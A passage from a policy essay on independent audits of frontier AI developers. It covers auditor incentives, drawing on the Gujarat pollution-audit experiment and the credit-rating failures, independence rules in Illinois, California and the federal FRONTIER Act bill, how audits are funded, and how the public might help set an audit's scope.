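4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old arrangement, where 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new arrangement, false passes were 80% less common. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms.

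About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new arrangement. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the Board reserved its harshest penalties for them.

J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the Board adopted random assignment in new guidelines in 2015.

### Carrying the result over to AI

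The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so the contribution of each is unknown. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the work, and repeat measurements are a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still wins clients. A law that copied only one of the four could easily fall short of the experiment's results.

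The experiment is also stronger evidence about auditors' honesty than about audit scope. Every auditor had to measure the same pollutants and fill in the same standard report, so plants could not choose an auditor who offered a narrower scope. The skipped measurements are the nearest equivalent to Larkspur's 500-hour audit, although in Gujarat the auditors apparently made up the missing readings.

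Repeat checks would be harder in AI because some findings depend on judgment. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, and a second evaluator could likewise rerun Larkspur's 100 requests. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether the company's head of safety has any real power. The market is also much smaller. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in the experiment each year, while a regulator assigning AI auditors might have only three to choose from, and one of those might be unfamiliar with biological weapons.

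Local conditions also helped. The evaluation funder 3ie cites court-monitored pollution regulation, citizen activism and broad agreement, even among the plants and auditors, that the old audits were not working. There is no such agreement about AI audits, which have barely begun.

Truthful reports led plants to cut pollution because the Board could fine them or shut them down. But even an honest compliance audit would give Harrow no reason to lower its limit.

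### The warning from credit ratings

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects licensed verifiers (IVOs) to repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate how safe each bundle was. If an agency employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. Agencies that refused to give the top rating lost business immediately, whereas the penalties for inflated ratings came years later and never threatened their survival.

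Customers may not push developers toward stricter IVOs. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because they would lose the building in a fire. But Scholl thinks some AI buyers might see a lenient IVO as a sign that the developer is focused on useful features, since neither the buyers nor the developer would bear all the losses from a disaster.

Research on ratings supports part of his argument. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

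Supporters of IVOs, including Fathom, point to the threat of losing a licence. But the rating agencies had government certification too. Regulators may also hesitate to close one of only three or four verifiers, just as governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. The threat would be more believable if the regulator could also impose smaller penalties, such as a fine or a six-month ban on new clients. The IVO section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets fines for developers but none for IVOs, although later rules might require corrective action.

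The bill's immunity for IVOs makes lawsuits a weak deterrent. Even a victim who alleged wilful misconduct would need clear and convincing evidence, and would lose if the IVO had followed the rules. Some protection is sensible, because one catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor and careful firms might refuse the work. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability at, say, ten times its fee. An IVO that charged $1 million would then risk $10 million for a careless audit, far more than the $745,000 fine that Scholl cites for the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

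Public oversight of auditors seems the most useful response because it doesn't depend on a disaster happening first. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects auditors, can fine them, and decides who may audit public companies. A similar inspector for AI could find from the file on Larkspur's 500-hour audit that nobody had regraded any answers.

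The laws and the bill provide weaker versions of this. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the IVOs' number, capacity and independence from the AI industry, but the office would study the market, not reopen individual audits. California will let anyone report misconduct by a registered auditor and protects auditors' employees who do so. The Illinois Act creates no body to supervise auditors.

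### What the independence rules cover

The next table compares the rules in the two state laws and the federal bill.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interests | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Same as Illinois | IVO must show independence from the AI industry; regulations supply the details |
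| Fees that depend on the result | Banned | No express ban; "reasonable compensation" allowed | Banned | Left to regulations |
| Cooling-off period | None | 12 months for the developer's former staff who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit | None | Left to regulations |
| Reviewing one's own work | No rule | Banned | No rule | Left to regulations |
| Compulsory rotation | None | None | None | None, unless regulations add it |

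Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* highlights two independence rules in the Illinois law, on financial interests and on fees. Both are useful, but neither addresses the auditor's interest in being rehired. A developer can't pay its auditor a bonus for a clean report, but it can hire a more lenient auditor for the next audit. Illinois also has no express rule against auditors selling other services to the developers they audit. An auditor with a $500,000 audit and a $5 million consulting contract from the same developer would have a strong reason not to displease it, and it is unclear whether the contract would count as a "financial interest". The auditor would at least have to describe how it manages conflicts of interest.

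California's test is broader and should cover the consulting contract, but legislators weakened its rule on changing jobs. According to the bill text from CalMatters, earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars the people doing the audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on it, so they can apply the day after they finish. An auditor who hopes to join Larkspur afterward may not want to embarrass its managers during the audit.

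California's exemption for licensed accountants covers these independence rules too.

### Is follow-up a form of self-review?

AB 1405's ban on self-review also covers any "assessment" that an auditor materially developed for the client. A very literal reading might stop an auditor from returning to its own earlier findings. That can't be the intent, because almost every repeat audit would then need a new firm.

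But suppose Larkspur's auditor returns to check the stricter grading it recommended and notices that the 100 requests were too easy, which it should have spotted last year. To report this, it would have to admit that its recommendation missed the main problem. An auditor is therefore badly placed to judge whether its own advice was good, though it can check whether the client followed it.

The FRONTIER Act worsens this conflict. An IVO judges how the developer responds to its recommendations and may later need those recommendations to defend its own licence, so it has good reason to keep insisting that they were right.

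Rotation would bring in an auditor with no such history. Before the 2002 reforms, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, supported mandatory rotation of financial auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

However, new auditors need time to learn how a company works. Suppose each audit of Larkspur takes 1,000 hours, of which a new auditor spends 300 on this learning and a returning one spends 100. Over six years, learning would take 800 hours with a single auditor, 1,000 with two auditors serving three-year terms, and 1,800 with six auditors serving one-year terms. Compared with keeping one auditor, three-year terms would use only 200 more of the 6,000 audit hours on learning, while changing auditors every year would use 1,000 more, a sixth of the total.

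Rotation also achieves little if the client picks the replacement. Gujarat already had its three-year limit when auditors were reporting false readings, and a lenient auditor who had to leave one plant could easily find work at another. A fixed term would work better if the developer could not renew it, end it early, or choose the next auditor. An auditor who knew that its successor would start by re-testing a sample of its recommendations would also have more reason to get them right.

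### Too few auditors

All of these rules shrink an already small pool of auditors. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that few people have both the technical and the governance knowledge to audit AI, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers. Miles Brundage, lead author on the AI Assurance Levels proposal, suggests combining accountants, cybersecurity testers, AI safety researchers and academics in one team.

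California's cooling-off rule suits this shortage fairly well, because it applies only to the person's former employer and former area of work. An engineer who ran Larkspur's biological tests could audit Harrow the day after leaving. A ban on anyone who recently worked in the industry would exclude many of the people who know what to check.

A longer ban on auditors joining the client afterwards is harder to judge. It would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but some talented people might refuse to audit if it closed off the best-paid jobs. Legislators could limit the ban to lead auditors, who have the most influence over scope.

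Non-profit evaluators avoid some of these conflicts. METR relies on donations and has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. It has no fee to lose by reporting bad news, but it still needs developers to give it access, and a developer that dislikes its questions can refuse the next project. Donations may also be unreliable if dozens of audits are required every year.

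Donations can also create conflicts of interest. Brundage's institute AVERI, which promotes auditing but doesn't plan to conduct audits, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026. Kahn lists Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, among AVERI's funders, and AVERI has also received donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. An employee who donates to an auditor may sincerely want more scrutiny but also own shares in the company being audited. The Illinois ban covers financial interests between the developer and the auditor but does not mention donations from the developer's staff.

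Disclosure rules could help readers judge such cases. According to Mondaq, IVOs in California will have to report each year the funding sources relevant to their independence. The FRONTIER Act's regulations would have to include a similar requirement.

### Who should pay?

Having the developer pay for the audit is simple, and it puts the cost on the company that creates the risk. Developers can also choose an auditor who understands their technology. The problem is that the same company then controls the budget, chooses the auditor and can replace that auditor.

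A levy would separate paying for audits from choosing the auditor. Suppose eight developers each need a $1.5 million audit, and the regulator wants another $3 million for repeat checks. The levy would have to raise $15 million, or just under $1.9 million per developer if split equally. That is less than 0.4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The regulator would then assign auditors at random from those with the right skills and no conflicts of interest. If developers still chose their own auditors, a shared pool would end negotiation over fees, but lenient auditors would still be more likely to be hired.

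Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to make IVOs improve their methods. Paying for accuracy may be a way around this. In Gujarat, auditors did not compete for clients but could earn 50% more by being accurate. An AI regulator could similarly give more work to auditors whose results were confirmed when someone else repeated their tests. This would work better for tests such as Larkspur's 100 requests than for judgements about governance, and it could discourage auditors from trying new methods that others can't yet repeat.

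Insurers have a more direct interest in the truth, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Kahn reports that they might require audits before covering AI developers or the businesses that rely on them. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it would have to pay for. If Larkspur's policy paid out at most $500 million, a $1 billion disaster and a $1 trillion disaster would cost the insurer the same. The insurer might sensibly spend its audit budget on common, moderate losses such as service failures, rather than on biological weapons. Insurers could be good at widening audits to cover other risks, but their audits are a poor substitute for audits of catastrophic risk.

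Government funding would remove the commercial pressure, but it would make audits depend on yearly budgets and on public salaries that can't match the developers' offers. Taxpayers would also bear a cost that the companies can easily afford. Government funding makes most sense for the repeat checks, which the government needs in order to know whether private auditors are doing their job.

A levy with assigned auditors and fixed terms therefore looks like the best long-term arrangement, though it needs a regulator with enough staff and more auditors than exist today. In the meantime, Illinois could require developers to publish the planned hours and tests for each audit and to explain any change of auditor. Listed American companies already have to disclose when they change auditors and whether they had disagreed with the previous one. With a similar rule, the public would at least find out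 if Larkspur dropped its auditor a month after the auditor asked about the unreleased model.

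## What say the public and affected communities have

Even if a regulator assigned auditors at random, the auditors would still need to know which questions matter to the people a model could hurt. Under current laws, legislators, officials, developers and auditors choose the questions, and everyone else has to rely on one of them to think of the right ones.

### Who counts as the community

Suppose Larkspur has 300 million users in 120 countries. They are the most obvious affected community, but a model can also hurt people who have never used it, such as the victim of a scam written with its help. If Larkspur's model helped someone start a pandemic, everyone would be affected. The workers who grade Larkspur's training data have an interest, and so do workers whose employers may replace them with its models. Residents near its data centres worry about noise, water and electricity bills.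 Civil society groups claim to speak for some of these people, and have staff who can read a long technical framework.

The relevant community therefore depends on the harm. People who live beside a data centre have a strong claim to be heard about its water use, but no special claim to be heard about biological weapons. A majority vote could also override the people harmed. If one in 1,000 users of Larkspur's chatbot became seriously dependent on it, those 300,000 people could still lose a vote among users by 999 to one.

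Most of Larkspur's users live outside Illinois and cannot vote for its legislators. However, the Illinois General Assembly did let any "member of the public" report a critical safety incident, with no requirement to live in the state, so a hospital in Kenya could presumably file a report.

### Four degrees of influence

Public influence over an audit can take four forms:

1. **Commenting on general rules.** A biologist tells the regulator that every developer should count partial answers as useful in its weapons tests.
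2. **Proposing questions for an audit.** The biologist asks Larkspur's next auditor to check how the staff graded partial answers. The auditor can decline.
3. **Sitting on a body that approves the scope.** The biologist joins a panel that can reject an audit plan with no regrading in it.
4. **Triggering a review.** After an incident, the biologist and others can force an audit that would not otherwise have happened.

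A group with only the last of these powers could force a review but could not stop Larkspur from hiring the firm that offers to spend 500 hours reading records. The powers work best together, but the laws offer little beyond the first.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | California | EU rules for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on general rules | No process in the Act | Yes | Consultation "as appropriate", and working groups | Yes, when the Code of Practice was drafted |
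| Propose audit questions | No | No | No | No |
| Sit on a body that approves the scope | No | No; expert panels advise on licences | No | No; an advisory forum gives general advice |
| Trigger a review | No, but anyone can report an incident | No, but a report could lead an official to order one | No, but anyone can report an incident | No, but some complaints could lead to one |

In Illinois, officials must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. The public can't obtain either kind through a freedom-of-information request. A developer's transparency report must include a way to contact the developer, and an auditor could check that it does, but the developer doesn't have to reply. Cities such as Chicago can't order broader audits of their own, because the Illinois General Assembly reserved the regulation of frontier models to the state.

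The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the public more influence over general rules. It would require the Under Secretary to follow the normal federal rulemaking procedure, which includes a right to petition for a new rule or a change to an old one. The biologist could therefore ask for a rule on partial answers without waiting for a consultation. The bill also provides for expert panels on specific catastrophic risks, but it reserves no seats on them for the public, and they would advise only on granting and revoking IVO licences.

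The bill also gives the public an indirect way to prompt a review. A member of the public could confidentially report that Larkspur had lost control of a model, and if Larkspur were a very large developer, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment. As in Illinois, officials would be free to ignore the report. The public's influence therefore depends largely on how officials sort the reports they receive. Singer and colleagues list this sorting among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk.

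California's legislators dropped from SB 813 a seven-seat commission that would have reserved one seat for civil society and another for workers, according to the Assembly committee. The enacted text, which the bill tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 813* (2026), instead has working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The state must consult "as appropriate" with any of a list of bodies that includes consumer, labour and civil society groups, so officials could comply without consulting a union.

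Nearly 1,000 people and organisations, including civil society groups, took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice. Model providers also had separate workshops with the drafters, and some of those groups complained that this gave the companies more influence. Under the AI Act, a firm that builds products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider to the Commission's AI Office. An ordinary user can complain to a national authority, which would have to ask the Commission to act. The EU expects somewhat more of online platforms. A recital (a non-binding explanatory passage) in the Digital Services Act encourages them to involve the groups most affected when they assess their risks.

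Outside AI, South Korea gives the public a stronger way to trigger audits. There, 300 or more adults can jointly ask the national audit board to examine a public agency, and a committee decides whether to accept the request. The screening makes frivolous audits less likely, and the signatures make a serious request awkward to ignore. The system covers public bodies, which owe citizens an account of their spending, so applying it to a private company would go further.

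### Facebook's civil rights audit

The best-known audit in which outside groups shaped the scope was voluntary. In May 2018, after pressure from civil rights groups and some members of Congress, Facebook asked Laura Murphy, a former director of the American Civil Liberties Union's Washington office, to lead a civil rights audit. Lawyers from the firm now called Relman Colfax worked with her.

Murphy began by consulting more than 90 civil rights organisations about what the audit should examine. Their concerns included voter suppression, hate speech, discriminatory advertising and the lack of civil rights expertise among Facebook's managers. She gave voter suppression priority because the midterm elections were only months away. Facebook would probably not have chosen these concerns itself, and they were very different from the seven points Google's privacy assessors had checked.

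In the later reports, the auditors covered new subjects and followed up on earlier promises. In March 2019, Facebook settled lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. The auditors described the planned changes in their June 2019 report and returned to them in their final report in July 2020. By then, Facebook had extended the restrictions to more of its advertising tools. The auditors also examined the company's use of algorithms more closely than before.

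The final report found serious problems. Facebook had strengthened its rules against voter suppression during the audit, but in May 2020 it left up posts in which President Trump made false claims about postal voting. The auditors thought these posts broke the rules, and called such decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". An auditor who checked only whether Facebook had adopted the promised policy would have reported a success.

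Facebook did not commit to every recommendation. It created a senior civil rights post, which Roy Austin filled in January 2021. That November the company, by then called Meta, reported on 117 recommendations and sub-recommendations. By its own count, it had carried out 65, was working on 42, was still considering eight and had declined two. In January 2025 it loosened its rules on hateful content and ended its main diversity programmes, which it could do because the audit was not binding.

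The audit shows that outside groups can widen a scope and keep the auditor's attention on old promises, but also that the choice of groups limits the scope. American organisations raised American problems, and the audit concentrated on the United States. Facebook commissioned a separate human rights assessment for Myanmar, where users had spread hatred of the Rohingya minority. People there arguably suffered more from Facebook's failures than anyone the main audit covered.

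### What auditors think of public involvement

In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed the field of algorithmic auditing. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved such audits or was directly relevant to them, received 152 responses to an anonymous survey and interviewed ten leading practitioners. Their six recommendations included directly involving in audits the people most likely to be harmed, telling people when an algorithm makes decisions about them, and setting up standard ways to report harm.

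The recommendations support each other. For example, a right to be consulted would have done little for New York's job applicants without notice that an employer was using a hiring tool.

The survey is useful evidence of how people in the field think, but it doesn't show that public involvement makes audits find more. It had about a third as many respondents as there were people in the catalogue, and those who replied may have cared more about accountability than those who didn't. The researchers also had ties to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded and which campaigns to give affected people more power over AI. A better test would compare similar audits with and without questions from the public, as Duflo and colleagues compared audits under different auditor incentives in Gujarat.

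### The Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is the largest experiment in letting outsiders judge a technology company. Users can appeal to it, and it invites public comments on its cases. It is not an auditor, because it is a permanent body that reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, recommend in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that AI developers set up independent bodies to judge specific decisions against the company's stated values. These bodies would need irrevocable funding, members from around the world with fixed terms, and published reasons for their decisions. The company would have to respond publicly even to advice it could reject. They contrast this model with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern that company under an agreement that is not public.

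According to Yoshino and Lemos, the Board has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta and more than 300 recommendations, of which Meta has adopted about 75% in whole or in part. The Board made that count, and "in part" could cover widely varying degrees of adoption. But the duty to respond would improve on the Illinois Act, which lets a developer ignore its auditor's recommendations without explanation.

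Users can ask the Board for a review but rarely get one. By the end of 2021, they had sent it more than a million appeals and it had decided about 20 cases. A similar system for AI audits would need a way to group complaints, so that 5,000 people reporting the same problem would have a better chance of review than one person with an unusual complaint.

Meta also keeps control of much of the evidence. When the Board considered Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it received 9,666 public comments and asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven, including questions about how its news feed had affected the visibility of his posts. The Board could still rule on the suspension without those answers, but it had no power to make Facebook explain whether its design had contributed to the problem. A public body that helped set the scope of an Illinois audit would be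 in a stronger position, because the auditor has a legal right to the necessary records.

### Catastrophes or everyday harms?

When people outside the industry can propose questions, many ask about harms that have already happened. Any consultation about Larkspur would probably focus mostly on discrimination, emotional dependence on chatbots and self-harm. The Illinois audit covers none of these because the Act concerns only catastrophic risk.

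Suppose Larkspur's chatbot contributes to one suicide a year for every million users. With 300 million users, that is 300 deaths a year. None would count toward the Illinois threshold, which requires 50 deaths in a single incident, because each death would be a separate incident.

One Illinois bill would have partly covered them. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which Representative Daniel Didech introduced as HB 4705, addressed both catastrophic risk and child safety risk. Child safety risk included chatbot behaviour towards a minor that, if a human did it, would amount to intentionally or recklessly causing self-harm or severe emotional distress. Providers of large chatbots would have had to publish a plan for managing this risk, and the public could have reported incidents.

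The bill's audit clause was much narrower than its list of risks. Only large frontier developers needed an auditor, so a company that built a popular children's chatbot on another firm's model would not have needed one. The maximum fine was $50,000 for a chatbot provider, compared with $1 million for a frontier developer. Didech also sponsored SB 315 in the House, and that law does not cover child safety.

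California's legislators have repeatedly proposed audit requirements for everyday harms and then removed them from the bills. The Assembly committee lists bills on biased health software and companion chatbots whose earlier versions would have required outside audits. In July 2026, two more chatbot bills that would require annual audits were before the legislature, and the committee noted that California had not enacted an audit requirement for any AI system.

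Supporters of a narrow audit can point out that catastrophic risk has no obvious group to campaign about it. The parents of a child who harmed himself after talking to a chatbot can testify at a hearing, but the victims of a future pandemic don't yet know who they are. If auditors followed public demand, they might spend most of their time on harms that already attract lawsuits and newspaper investigations. Dario Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing prioritizes catastrophic risk, naming cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

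Other laws also cover everyday harms. A court can hear a discrimination claim whether or not an auditor looked for discrimination. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to protect minors and to regulate how companies deploy and use AI, so states could require separate audits of chatbots.

Supporters of a broader audit reply that those laws often depend on victims discovering what happened. A user can't easily tell whether Larkspur trained its chatbot to keep lonely people talking, but an auditor with access to the training records could. Everyday harms are also better evidence of how a company behaves, because they happen often enough to measure. If Larkspur's managers ignored 400 internal warnings about self-harm, an auditor should trust their assurances about biological weapons less.

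I think the broader side is right that these harms need auditing, but they need a different audit, as the narrower side argues. A psychologist who studies dependence and a biologist who tests weapons requests have little work in common, and a single conclusion about both would be hard to interpret. Two audits with separate budgets would stop either subject from crowding out the other. The auditors could share their findings on governance, so that both learned of the 400 ignored warnings.

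### Can the public help to set the scope of a secret audit?

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence from outsiders. A public hearing on how Larkspur's filters detect weapons requests would help people evade them. But the public can propose questions for an audit without seeing the evidence. For example, people could ask whether Larkspur tests its filters against requests in other languages, and the auditor could examine the records in private.

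Larkspur could still tidy the relevant records if the auditor announced its questions in advance, so it would be better to publish the chosen questions only after collecting the evidence.

Lack of expertise matters more when people approve a scope than when they propose questions. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the SB 813 commission, arguing that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, infrastructure and everything else it would cover. That is a fair criticism of a small body that writes technical standards, but a much weaker reason not to ask the public what has gone wrong. In 2020, Twitter users with nothing more than some photographs noticed that the site's automatic cropping tool tended to favour white faces over Black ones, and the company later confirmed it.

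It is harder to ensure that respondents are representative. Well-funded groups have staff to write submissions, and companies can organise campaigns. When the US Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including about 8.5 million from a campaign the broadband industry funded. An auditor should therefore never choose questions by counting submissions.

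One solution is to let a small panel choose from the public's suggestions. Suppose Larkspur's 2,000-hour audit has the 400-hour reserve described earlier, and the law sets aside 120 of those hours for public questions. At 30 hours each, the auditor could answer four. Anyone could submit a question. The regulator would draw 15 people by lot, and they would pick the four questions after hearing from affected groups and technical advisers. The panel would need no confidential information. Public questions would take up 6% of the audit and no time from its core, so they could hardly dilute it.

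The auditor should be able to refuse a question that can't be answered or is outside the audit criteria, but should have to explain the refusal in the report. In Illinois, the audit criteria would rule out asking whether Larkspur's chatbot is addictive, unless the legislature broadened the audit or created a second one. The panel could still ask whether Larkspur's staff followed up on outside warnings about dangerous answers, if Larkspur's framework promised they would.

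The public also needs answers. If Larkspur could redact all four answers, the consultation would be pointless. The law could require the report to state in one unredacted sentence whether the answer to each question was yes, no or unknown. The evidence could stay secret. If even a one-word answer would be dangerous, for example because it would confirm an unrepaired security flaw, the auditor could delay it until Larkspur had fixed the problem. An official should have to approve the delay, because Larkspur would otherwise have a reason to leave the flaw unrepaired.
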